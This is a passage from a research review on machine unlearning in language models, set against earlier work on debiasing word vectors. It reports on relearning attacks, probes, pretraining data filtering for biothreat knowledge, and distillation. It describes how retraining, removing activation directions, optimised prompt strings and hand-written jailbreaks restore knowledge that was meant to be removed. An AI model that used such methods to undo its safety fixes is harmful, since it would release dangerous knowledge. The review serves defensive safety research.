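The results were different for facts learned in fine-tuning. When Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on the invented birthdays and then applied unlearning, the recovery rate was still high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. The never-trained model's accuracy of 31.2% would itself count as a recovery rate of at least 31%, so those two methods may have removed nearly all of the knowledge. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does. If so, tests on facts learned in fine-tuning make unlearning look too effective. This would affect TOFU, a widely used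 benchmark in which researchers teach a model the biographies of invented authors and then try to make it forget them.

A low recovery rate would not prove that the knowledge is gone either. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not expose the others. The test also only works on independent facts, so it can't measure whether a model has lost a skill such as programming.

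*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) found that light retraining on unrelated text restored most of the dangerous knowledge in unlearned models. The paper cites Gonen and Goldberg's work on word vectors.

### Where the hidden knowledge stays

In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked for the neurons responsible. They estimated each neuron's influence on a correct answer by multiplying its activation $h$ by the rate at which the answer's probability changes with that activation:

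$$A=h\cdot\frac{\partial P(y\mid x)}{\partial h}$$

A neuron has a positive influence if it makes the answer more likely. Erasing a fact should shrink the positive influences, but after unlearning they mostly survived, while negative influences grew. Unlearning had trained some neurons to mask the knowledge and left the neurons that supported it in place.

Yang and colleagues then tried to prevent the masking with SSIUU, a method that adds a penalty to gradient difference whenever a neuron's negative influence changes, so training has to reduce the positive influences instead. They compared it with other methods on facts about celebrities that Llama 3.2 3B had learned in pretraining. The original model answered 91.9% of the questions correctly, and each method reduced this to zero. The table shows accuracy on forgotten facts that were not used in retraining.

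| Method | Retrained on 10% of the forgotten facts | Retrained on 30% | Retrained on ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68.4% | 73.3% | 16.7% |
| Gradient difference | 48.1% | 54.8% | 33.3% |
| RMU | 52.6% | 75.5% | 14.3% |
| NPO | 18.3% | 18.8% | 18.6% |
| SSIUU | 14.8% | 14.3% | 13.3% |

SSIUU's large improvement over gradient difference suggests that masking neurons make unlearning fragile. Its small advantage over NPO is less certain because several scores match simple fractions, such as 4 out of 27, and so may come from only a few dozen questions. The gap was wider with another model, Qwen 2.5 3B, where NPO scored 47.9% and SSIUU scored 29.4% after retraining on 30% of the facts.

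Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, explain how knowledge can remain in a model's activations without affecting its answers. The last layer of a language model turns the final activation $R$ into a score for every possible token, using a matrix $W$ and a vector $b$:

$$V=WR+b$$

Suppose there is a direction $v$ for which $Wv$ has the same value $\lambda$ for every token. Moving the activation a distance $t$ along $v$ then adds $t\lambda$ to every score, which leaves the probabilities unchanged because they depend only on the differences between scores. A fact that varies only along $v$ is therefore fully present in the activation but doesn't affect the output. Hard debiasing failed for a different reason, which is that gender information lay outside the direction it removed.

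This argument proves only that such hiding is possible. To see whether it happens, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a probe at each layer to write out the answers the model was supposed to forget. They trained the probes on 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest. On three benchmarks, the probes generally recovered more of this information than the model's own answers revealed. For example, when asked what year a television presenter had hosted a party, the model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, but a probe three layers before the end produced the correct year, 2005.

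RMU had looked safe in earlier tests with linear probes, but this more flexible kind of probe found leaks. As with concept erasure, passing a test with one kind of probe didn't guarantee passing with another. But the comparison doesn't include a model that was never trained on the facts, and the 400 TOFU questions cover only 20 authors. A probe trained on some facts about an author might be able to predict others, so part of the apparent leak may be inference.

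The wording of the training text also matters. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made a model forget the full names of some of the invented authors in TOFU, then retrained it on either other facts about the same authors or the full names of different authors. Retraining on the different authors' names brought back more of the forgotten names, even though that text never mentioned the first group. Its questions had almost the same structure as the forgotten ones, which suggests the model had partly learned to fail on questions of a certain form. Paraphrasing the forget set in many ways before unlearning reduced this effect.

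### Which unlearning methods hold up best

No method is best on every test, and researchers seldom compare the newest methods directly. The evidence for SSIUU is the most relevant to knowledge from pretraining, because Yang and colleagues tested it on facts that the retraining did not include. Among the older methods, NPO usually resists retraining better than gradient ascent, gradient difference and RMU.

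Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method, PARS, did best on a benchmark of news articles. It trains the model against probes at several layers, much as Elazar and Goldberg trained their encoder against an adversary. The table shows scores for answering questions about the articles and for reproducing their text, before and after brief retraining on part of the forget set. Lower scores are better.

| Method | Questions: before → after | Reproducing text: before → after |
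|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 53.4 → 57.1 | 22.5 → 73.2 |
| NPO | 41.3 → 50.1 | 0.3 → 41.5 |
| SAM, designed to resist retraining | 42.3 → 50.1 | 0.0 → 41.3 |
| PARS | 40.1 → 45.3 | 0.9 → 26.8 |

The original model scored 63.7 and 56.3. After retraining, the model unlearned with gradient difference reproduced more text than the original, so the retraining must have taught it something new. This test therefore measures both recovered knowledge and new learning. The paper also claims that PARS reproduced 61% less text than SAM after retraining, but these scores imply 35% less. On TOFU, PARS and NPO scored the same after retraining.

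Other recent results are mixed. *BLADE* (2026) introduced a method that scored 0.970 out of 1 on a combined measure of forgetting and usefulness on TOFU, compared with 0.828 for the next-best method, but it still did worse after the researchers retrained the model on the forget set. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reported that its method resisted relearning better than gradient ascent and NPO, but not as well as a model retrained without the data. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) suggests one reason for these failures. Most methods change activations mainly along their most prominent directions, and retraining easily reverses those changes. Changes along minor directions tend to survive, so the paper proposes a method that makes more of them.

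### Keeping the knowledge out of pretraining

The most direct way to keep knowledge out of a model is never to teach it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to biological threats. The unfiltered model shows what pretraining on those documents teaches, and the filtered models approximate a model that never saw such material.

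Their filter first searches each document for terms from a list compiled from 24,453 scientific papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the total, go straight into the training data. A small classifier can then check the rest. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used to train the model. For the main part of pretraining, the researchers used only the word list, which removed 8.4% of the documents, including some harmless ones.

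The researchers tested the models on WMDP's biology questions, after removing those that other models could answer from the options alone. Always choosing the longest answer gives 46% accuracy on the full test. When the questions did not list the options, the filtered models scored no better than chance, and their general abilities showed no decline.

The filtered models also resisted relearning on up to 300 million tokens of biology text over 10,000 steps, while safeguards added after pretraining typically fail within a few hundred. Circuit breaking, one of the strongest of these safeguards, disrupts a model's activations on harmful text, much as RMU does. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models' ignorance of the subject.

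O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many, since someone able to run a hundred could run thousands more at little cost. They think getting good training data may be a bigger obstacle. The WMDP dataset and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material could be harder to obtain.

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone puts in its prompt. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall, but no combination withstood every test. The researchers also tried adding false documents about biological threats to the training data, but this often raised the models' scores, perhaps because text that resembled biology helped them guess.

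Filtering training data also seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. Models trained without toxic text are not reliably harder to make toxic. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that scientific knowledge is precise and comes from relatively few documents, while a tendency such as rudeness doesn't depend on precise knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that filtering works better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

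It is also unclear whether a model could work out dangerous facts from harmless documents (*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, 2026). Larger models might be better at this, but *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites evidence from models of up to 1.8 billion parameters that filtering reduces performance on the target subject more as models grow.

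### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh one

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed that a model can retain knowledge even when its outputs match those of a model that never had it. They trained one small model on English and Korean, and another on English alone as a baseline that had never learned Korean. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the baseline's output probabilities on both languages until the difference was almost zero.

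The bilingual model now behaved as if it had never seen Korean, but it relearned the language much faster than the baseline did. A new model with random initial weights, trained to imitate the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the baseline. The same happened when the target was multiplication and division. By Ren and colleagues' definition, which compares only outputs, the imitation was successful unlearning, even though it had not removed the knowledge from the bilingual model.

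Lee and colleagues made unlearning more durable through distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's outputs. They applied an ordinary unlearning method to a model, then distilled the result into a new one. The new model starts with random weights, which contain no hidden knowledge, and learns only what the old one's outputs show. This greatly slowed relearning, in some cases to nearly the baseline's speed, but it worked less well when the original unlearning was poor.

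Training a new model is expensive, so they also tried damaging the old one and repairing it by distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is random noise and $\beta$ sets its scale. A higher $\alpha$ destroys more of the old weights, which makes the unlearning more durable but requires more compute to repair the model. At its strongest setting, the method was as durable as retraining with perfectly filtered data and used 60–80% of the compute. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires deciding whether to keep each document.

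These results come from small models on artificial tasks. In a more realistic test with WMDP and the two-billion-parameter model Gemma 2, the method slowed relearning but lowered general-knowledge scores by 4.88%, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute the lower scores to insufficient repair, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining used. The method makes most sense for developers who already plan to distil a large model into a cheaper one, because they can do the unlearning first at little extra cost.

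### Confining knowledge to parts that can be deleted

Filtering depends on labels, which contain mistakes. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Data Filtering* that when the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of the target documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are real targets. They instead train on all the data and try to store the unwanted knowledge in one removable part of the network. Their method builds on *Gradient Routing* (2024), which introduced a way to control which parts of a network learn from which data.

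Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. In each block of the network, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons. Articles labelled as biology could change only these reserved parts. While training on some of the other articles, they switched the reserved parts off so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. The remaining articles trained the whole network. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

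They then measured how much retraining each model needed to predict biology text as well as an ordinary model did.

| Model | Retraining steps | Tokens of biology text |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearned with RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Trained without biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Trained without biology, medicine, chemistry or environment articles | 350 | 92 million |
| Knowledge confined, then deleted | 350 | 92 million |

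Confinement was as durable as strict filtering, but it let the model learn from articles on medicine and chemistry. Training needed about 5% or 6% more compute to reach the same general performance.

The method also tolerates missing labels. In an experiment with English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues left 20% of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model retained about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. Once the reserved parts had begun to specialise in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text also changed mostly those parts.

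A developer could keep the version with the knowledge for trusted users and release the one without it. But the models were very small, and the researchers measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could help anyone do something dangerous.

### Suppressing a subject throughout pretraining

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with unlearning during pretraining. They removed the documents with the most medical content, which made up 20% of the training text. After every 50 steps of ordinary training on the rest, they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents. The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers each model then needed to train on to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

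| Model size | Filtering only | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million parameters | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, relearning took about 20 times as much text after suppression as after filtering alone. Suppression had little effect on general text prediction, but it hurt performance in biology, the subject closest to medicine, somewhat more than filtering did. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) had proposed a finer kind of filtering that hides individual words instead of whole documents. In Glarou and Jaggi's comparison, the largest model trained that way needed 0.23 million tokens to relearn.

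These token counts cannot be compared with those of O'Brien and colleagues, who measured answers to questions about biological threats. A model may pick up the style and vocabulary of medical papers long before it learns the facts in them. Even 2.09 million tokens is little text, so the ratio between methods matters more than the totals.

The models with suppression learned medicine more slowly than models that had seen less of it. By the standard of the relearning test, this is better than removal, but it does not prove that the knowledge is absent. Deeb and Roger had warned that some methods slow fine-tuning without removing anything, so they measured the recovery of separate facts instead of speed. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the retraining, the advantage over word-level filtering on medical questions disappeared.

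### Does it matter when the fix is applied?

Gonen and Goldberg thought bias should be removed during training, and the results for language models support them. But timing can't be all that matters, because GN-GloVe, the training-time method they tested, left most of the bias recoverable.

Like Shilov and colleagues' method, GN-GloVe reserves a part that users can delete later, in this case a coordinate for gender. But it still fits the rest of each vector to the original text, so stereotyped words keep the same neighbours. Shilov and colleagues blocked labelled biology articles from changing anything outside the reserved parts, and filtering removes the target documents from the training data. A training-time fix works when it stops the unwanted text from shaping the rest of the model.

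That is much easier for biology, which has articles of its own, than for gender stereotypes, which are spread through ordinary text.

### When suppression may be enough

Most of these tests assume that someone can retrain the model. Users of a commercial chatbot usually can't, because the company keeps the weights and returns only answers. Ren and colleagues argue that suppression may be enough if a model doesn't reproduce the target knowledge in the conditions where people will use it, and that developers may even prefer suppression. Deeb and Roger also concede that safety may not require removal, since making information hard enough to reach could suffice.

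*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* notes that a company that controls access to its model can also use classifiers to check requests, answers and the model's activations. Suppression then doesn't have to work alone. Suppressing knowledge instead of deleting it also lets the company make it available to selected customers for legitimate uses, such as vaccine research.

The strength of this argument depends on how completely the company controls the model. Yang and colleagues point out that some companies let customers fine-tune models, and that ordinary fine-tuning can accidentally restore forgotten knowledge. If someone stole the weights, the company would lose control altogether. Even without access to the weights, a user may find a prompt that gets past the suppression, and Deeb and Roger note that developers tend to overestimate how well their models resist such prompts.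 O'Brien and colleagues think filtering can be useful for closed models too, because a model that resists many kinds of retraining probably lacks the dangerous knowledge.

The argument for suppression fails for a model with public weights, because anyone can retrain it and the developer can't recall the copies. It also fails when the law requires deletion of someone's data, since a model that only suppresses the data still contains it. The argument is strongest when a company keeps the weights private, allows no fine-tuning, and could tolerate an occasional leak.

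## What alignment researchers took from the debiasing literature and what they missed

Alignment researchers took up the mathematical tools of debiasing more readily than the critique of those tools. The paper that identified the refusal direction cites a lot of work on removing gender from vectors, but not Gonen and Goldberg's evidence that deleting a direction can leave the bias behind. Alignment researchers still arrived at much the same advice about testing as the critics of debiasing, though those who credit a source mostly credit computer security. The fairness literature also has lessons about what to measure and who is made worse off by a fix, which alignment researchers have learned late or hardly at all.

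### Who cites the critique

Of five closely related papers from 2024, only one cites Gonen and Goldberg's critique, and only in a single sentence. Łucki and colleagues end their survey of earlier work on unlearning by saying that the critique demonstrated the importance of careful evaluation, without describing its experiments. When they later argue that a test should adapt to the defence it examines, they credit research on security and safety.

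Arditi and colleagues drew much more on debiasing. They cite Bolukbasi and colleagues to support the idea that directions in a model's activations correspond to meaningful features. They also cite *Null It Out*, *LEACE* and *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* as evidence that treating concepts as directions helps to erase them. Their reference list leaves out Gonen and Goldberg's critique, although both also co-wrote *Null It Out*. The omission is understandable because they wanted to disable refusal, so they needed a way to remove a direction more than a warning about what would remain, which in their case was the ability to give harmful answers.

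The other three papers don't cite the critique either. Lee and colleagues' study of toxicity in GPT-2 cites a paper on gender bias in generated text, and takes its account of how value vectors promote particular words from a 2022 paper that Goldberg co-wrote. Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, cite two papers on bias in language models. Deeb and Roger cite no debiasing work. They say a 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues on evaluating defences against adversarial attacks inspired their recommendations.

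Five papers are a small sample, but all of them deal with fixes that someone can undo, so one would expect them to cite the critique. Researchers may have read it without citing it, and a one-sentence citation is weak evidence that it influenced the experiments.

Some researchers worked on both debiasing and alignment. Shauli Ravfogel led *Null It Out* and two later papers on concept erasure, and co-wrote *LEACE*. In 2024 he also co-wrote *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, which tests unlearning by examining a model's weights instead of relying on its answers. Deeb and Roger cite that paper as part of the evidence that unlearning is easy to defeat. Yonatan Belinkov co-wrote the 2021 study in which debiasing made biases easier to detect inside a model. He later co-wrote a paper that Arditi and colleagues and Lynch and colleagues both cite as evidence that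 fine-tuning changes a model's internals relatively little. Nora Belrose led the work on LEACE before helping to apply concept editing to refusal. Researchers could therefore have carried ideas between the fields without citing the earlier work.

### How rarely safety and ethics researchers write together

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate the AI safety and AI ethics communities are. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 machine learning and language processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 papers about AI safety or AI ethics, which includes research on fairness and social bias. They labelled each author by the keywords in their papers, and linked two authors if they had written a paper together.

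Overall, 83.1% of the links joined authors from the same community. The figure was 73.5% for links involving safety researchers and 68.2% for links involving ethics researchers. It may seem odd that the overall figure is higher than both, but a link between the communities counts against each of them and only once in the total. If there are $a$ links within safety, $b$ within ethics and $c$ between them, then

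$$\frac{a}{a+c}=0.735,\quad\frac{b}{b+c}=0.682\quad\Rightarrow\quad\frac{a+b}{a+b+c}=0.831$$

The exact match suggests that the calculation either leaves out authors who have written about both subjects or assigns each of them to only one subject. Those authors make up 51% of the network, so the 83.1% figure may overstate the separation.

The gap looks smaller on other measures. Roytburg and Miller found that 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher were connected within five steps along the network, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels at random. They also emphasise that a few people link the two communities, since the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between them. But the figure was 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of this concentration is not due to the split between safety and ethics.

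The study measures co-authorship, so it doesn't show who reads or cites whom. It also excludes preprints and everything before 2020, including the critique itself. Its results are consistent with the small number of citations but don't explain it.

### The same advice about testing

Lynch and colleagues found a fault in unlearning research similar to the one Gonen and Goldberg had found in debiasing research. They examined a version of Llama 2 that Eldan and Russinovich had trained in 2023 to forget the Harry Potter books. The training text replaced terms specific to the books with generic ones. Eldan and Russinovich measured success with a score called Familiarity, for which GPT-4 judged how the model continued passages about Harry Potter. A continuation earned 1 point for a detail unique to the books, 0.2 for something typical of them, such as wizards, and 0 otherwise. The average score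 fell by 77%.

To score well on this test, a model has to write the terms that its training taught it to avoid. GN-GloVe had a similar problem, because the projection on the gender line was both its target and its score. Lynch and colleagues therefore used GPT-4 to create 1,239 trivia questions, which the model could answer without writing in the style of the books. It did almost as well as the original model when choosing between two answers, and better than the original when writing short answers.

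Lynch and colleagues also trained new linear probes on the activations of both models. For questions with an implausible wrong option, the probes found the correct answer as accurately in the unlearned model as in the original. Brief retraining on excerpts from the books then brought the Familiarity score close to its original level. Of 17 earlier works they surveyed, only two included a search for knowledge inside the model, and only one included an attempt to retrain it.

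Deeb and Roger turned the demand for harder tests into an explicit objective. If $V$ is the set of forgotten facts held back from the attacker, the best unlearning method $U^*$ is the one that does best against the strongest attack:

$$U^*=\arg\min_{U}\;\max_{\text{attack}}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\text{accuracy on }V\text{ after the attack}\big]$$

Nobody can try every attack, so a test gives only a lower bound on what someone could recover. RMU, for example, withstood many automated attacks before people broke it with prompts written by hand.

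Recent benchmarks follow the same principle. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) scores a method by the highest accuracy that any of several jailbreaks achieves, so resisting the other attacks can't make up for one serious weakness. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) found that methods like NPO better resisted retraining on the forgotten subject, while methods like RMU better resisted retraining on other subjects, so one test is not enough. That pattern did not hold in Łucki and colleagues' experiments, where retraining on ten examples from the retain set, which covered neighbouring subjects, restored more accuracy after RMU than after NPO.

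Alignment and debiasing researchers may both have learned to attack their own fixes from work on adversarial machine learning, rather than from each other. Elazar and Goldberg were already using a security term, "attacker", for their newly trained classifier in 2018.

### Measures inside a model may not predict harm

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues warned that an embedding's bias score may not predict bias in use. A similar problem arises in alignment research, where tests of a model's internals can find no sign of the knowledge a safety fix was meant to remove, even though the model can still produce it in its outputs.

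Łucki and colleagues compared two unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, with ordinary safety training by DPO. They applied all three to the same subject in Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, and measured accuracy on WMDP's four-option biology questions. The original model scored 64.4%.

| Way of recovering the knowledge | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Reading answers from each layer | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
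| Removing a direction at each layer | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Adding an optimised string before the question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Deleting a small set of weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |

The second row uses the logit lens, which converts the activations at each layer into scores for the possible answers. RMU looks safest on this test, since its best layer scores only a little above the 25% expected from guessing. But RMU did worst when the researchers removed a direction from the activations without changing any weights. They found that direction by comparing the average activations of the original and unlearned models, much as Arditi and colleagues had found the refusal direction. A developer who chose between these methods by the logit lens would have picked the one whose knowledge was easiest to restore.

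Researchers can also make the opposite mistake of assuming that a recovered score means the model has become useful to an attacker. RMU makes a model write gibberish when it detects a dangerous subject. Łucki and colleagues found that some optimised strings restored most of the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions without necessarily restoring its ability to hold a conversation. Other strings made it talk normally again, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident. Either measure alone can therefore overstate how helpful the model would be to an attacker. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* recommends also asking models to write their own answers, since multiple-choice tests can miss damage to abilities the model was supposed to keep.

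### Defining the harm before choosing what to remove

Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, surveyed 146 papers on bias in language processing and found that many never clearly explained what harm their work was meant to prevent. They urged researchers to state which behaviours are harmful, in what ways, to whom and why. Because word-vector researchers skipped this step, they worked to lower clustering scores without agreeing on which associations between words were harmful.

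Unlearning research often skips a similar step, because its benchmarks usually supply the text to forget. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, studied what happens when a developer has only a request, such as a demand that a model stop reproducing a song. They defined the harm narrowly. The model should no longer recite the work, but it should still be able to answer questions about it, such as where the Dursleys make Harry Potter sleep (in the cupboard under the stairs). They gave the model 100 characters of a work, $x$, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 100, $z$:

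$$p(z\mid x)=\prod_t p(z_t\mid x,z_{<t})$$

Here $z_t$ is the next token and $z_{<t}$ are the tokens before it. A passage counts as extractable if this probability is at least 0.001.

Even with such a clear definition, it was hard to find the right text to unlearn. Jha and colleagues studied 4,616 hit songs and 50 books, and found pieces of them throughout web text. Lines from "Never Gonna Give You Up" appeared in a programming answer, a news report about a flash mob and a review of a sandwich. Text can also match a song without coming from it. About 20% of a 2025 song by The Weeknd matched text that predated it, because the song quotes a poem from 1910.

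The researchers used a standard keyword search to collect text related to 50 works requested for suppression, then trained models to unlearn that text with a variant of NPO. Averaged over six models, the number of extractable passages fell by 21.4% for the requested works and 23.4% for other works. In Llama 3.1 8B, it fell by 28.9% for the requested works and 51.2% for the others. When the researchers used the exact test passages for unlearning, the model almost stopped reciting the requested works, but it also recited far less of the others and lost some general abilities.

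Blodgett and colleagues' advice is therefore necessary but not sufficient. A clear definition let Jha and colleagues see that the fix was hitting the wrong target, which a test limited to the requested works would have missed. But the definition didn't give them a way to hit the right target.

### Related facts can rebuild a deleted one

Deleting a sensitive attribute does little if other features reveal it. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2012) called this problem redundant encoding in their classic account, *Fairness Through Awareness*. A decision-maker who can't use group membership can use other information that is practically equivalent to it. Gonen and Goldberg's résumé screener, for example, learns to favour men from words that male applicants use more often.

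Facts in a language model are similarly redundant, but they can be linked logically as well as statistically. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Harry Potter books. If unlearning removes the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, a model can still infer it if it retains the fact that Arthur Weasley is the father of both. The paper builds on recent work on unlearning and doesn't cite Dwork and colleagues.

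Under its definition, a model has deeply forgotten a fact only if it has lost confidence both in the fact and in every chain of other facts that implies it. A chain is only as strong as its weakest fact, so the model's confidence in a chain $P$ is

$$C(P)=\min_{t\in P}u(t)$$

where $u(t)$ is its confidence in fact $t$. Wang and colleagues searched for the chains behind 100 facts in each of two models. They then unlearned either the facts alone, the facts and everything in the chains, or the facts and a small selection of supporting facts. They chose that selection by finding the cheapest set that breaks every known chain, treating facts the model is surer of as more expensive to lose.

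The table shows results for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, using NPO with extra training on text to retain. The last column is the share of questions about nearby facts for which the model's answer didn't change.

| What the model unlearned | Forgetting score | Nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| The target facts only | 0.387 | 92.6% |
| The targets and all supporting facts | 0.999 | 19.6% |
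| The targets and selected supporting facts | 0.583 | 84.4% |

Unlearning everything in the chains badly damaged the model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects. With gradient ascent, scores on both neighbouring questions and a reasoning test fell to zero. He and colleagues had proved that concept erasure faces a similar conflict when the concept is correlated with a task. In both cases, the information that reveals the target is also useful for other purposes.

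The forgetting scores measure how much the model's confidence in the supporting chains has fallen, so they need some caution. Two of the three approaches train the model directly to lose confidence in supporting facts, and the third leaves those facts alone. The comparison therefore favours the approaches that minimise something close to the score, which is the fault that Lynch and colleagues found in Familiarity. A more independent test would ask the unlearned model to work out the target fact. The model that gradient ascent ruined also gets a perfect forgetting score.

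### Who bears the cost of a fix

A fix can work well on average and still make a system worse for some of its users. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found that methods for making language models less toxic harmed the models' handling of African American English more than their handling of English associated with white speakers. They traced this to the data used to recognise toxicity, in which harmless text is more likely to be labelled toxic if it contains certain dialect features or mentions a minority group. A model trained on such labels learns to avoid the dialect as well as toxic language.

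Safety and unlearning studies usually check for damage with an average. Lee and colleagues, for example, reported how well GPT-2 predicted ordinary text after DPO had made it less toxic. The model's average error rose only slightly, but an average can't show whether the error rose mainly on one dialect. Łucki and colleagues likewise reported overall accuracy on MMLU, a test of general ability covering 57 subjects.

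Unlearning researchers have begun to look for uneven harms, but mostly across subjects rather than people. Eldan and Russinovich had found little damage to their model's general abilities. Lynch and colleagues tested topics closer to Harry Potter and found that the model had also become less familiar with English mythology and with how the films were made. *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning* (Wei and colleagues, 2024) looks at people instead, and argues that the usual evaluations understate the risk to minorities. A small group contributes few examples to an average, so the average can hide what happens to that group.

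Developers could learn much of what they need by reporting the results of existing tests separately for different dialects and groups. This takes far less work than developing a new unlearning method, and Xu and colleagues' results are a good reason to do it whenever developers use a toxicity classifier to help choose training data.

### When exposure helps

Removing toxic text from training data, the obvious way to make a model less toxic, can make the problem harder to fix later. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, pretrained small language models on ordinary web text mixed with different amounts of text from 4chan, a web forum known for abusive posts. Models trained on more 4chan text represented toxicity more distinctly from other concepts, though they also wrote more toxic text at first. But when the researchers adjusted the models' activations to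 reduce toxicity, models trained on some 4chan text reached a better balance between low toxicity and general ability than models trained on none.

A plausible explanation is that an adjustment does less damage when the concept has its own direction. If toxicity shares a direction with informal language, for example, suppressing one also suppresses the other. More examples of toxic text help a model distinguish the two.

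In fairness research, Dwork and colleagues had argued that treating people fairly can require knowing which group they belong to. Mendelson and Belinkov found that models trained to resist a shortcut represented it more clearly. Sun and colleagues' experiments on racial associations also support the idea that a model must recognise a stereotype to avoid it.

The lesson applies to tendencies more than to dangerous knowledge. A model has to recognise insults to avoid them reliably, but it can be harmless without knowing how to make a pathogen. Li and colleagues' remedy is also a form of suppression, so it makes most sense when the developer keeps the model's weights private.

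### Where the precedent fails to carry over

Debiasing mostly deals with harm that nobody intends. Gonen and Goldberg's résumé screener picks up gender by accident, so the harm depends on what a model tends to learn in ordinary training. Safety work also has to consider people who deliberately try to recover knowledge that a fix was meant to remove. Łucki and colleagues count unlearning as a failure if even one method recovers a significant amount of accuracy without teaching the model the answers. A fix that defeats 99 out of 100 attacks fails by that standard, even though removing 99% of a hiring gap would be a great success for a debiasing method.

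An attacker's level of access also matters. Łucki and colleagues assume that the attacker can change the model's weights and activations, and has either the original model or a substitute made by fine-tuning the protected one. RMU's designers promised protection only against people who can't see inside the model. Łucki and colleagues' assumption suits models with public weights better than commercial chatbots. Debiasing has no close equivalent to this difference in access, because anyone who builds a program on published word vectors already has everything needed to recover the bias.

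The targets also differ. A gender stereotype in word vectors is a statistical association, so a classifier that can predict it captures most of it. Helping someone build a weapon is a skill that involves choosing among facts, ordering steps and noticing mistakes. Tests like Deeb and Roger's require independent facts, so they can't measure such a skill. Recovering facts, or failing to, therefore doesn't establish whether a dangerous skill has survived.

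Alignment researchers have a large advantage because they can sometimes build a baseline that debiasing lacked, a model that was never trained on the unwanted material. O'Brien and colleagues did this for biological threats. The best evidence about unlearning is therefore stronger than the evidence that inspired the comparison with debiasing.

That advantage applies only to targets that come from identifiable documents. Toxicity, flattery and dishonesty appear throughout ordinary writing, so researchers trying to remove them from a model face the same difficulty as those who tried to specify a fair vocabulary.
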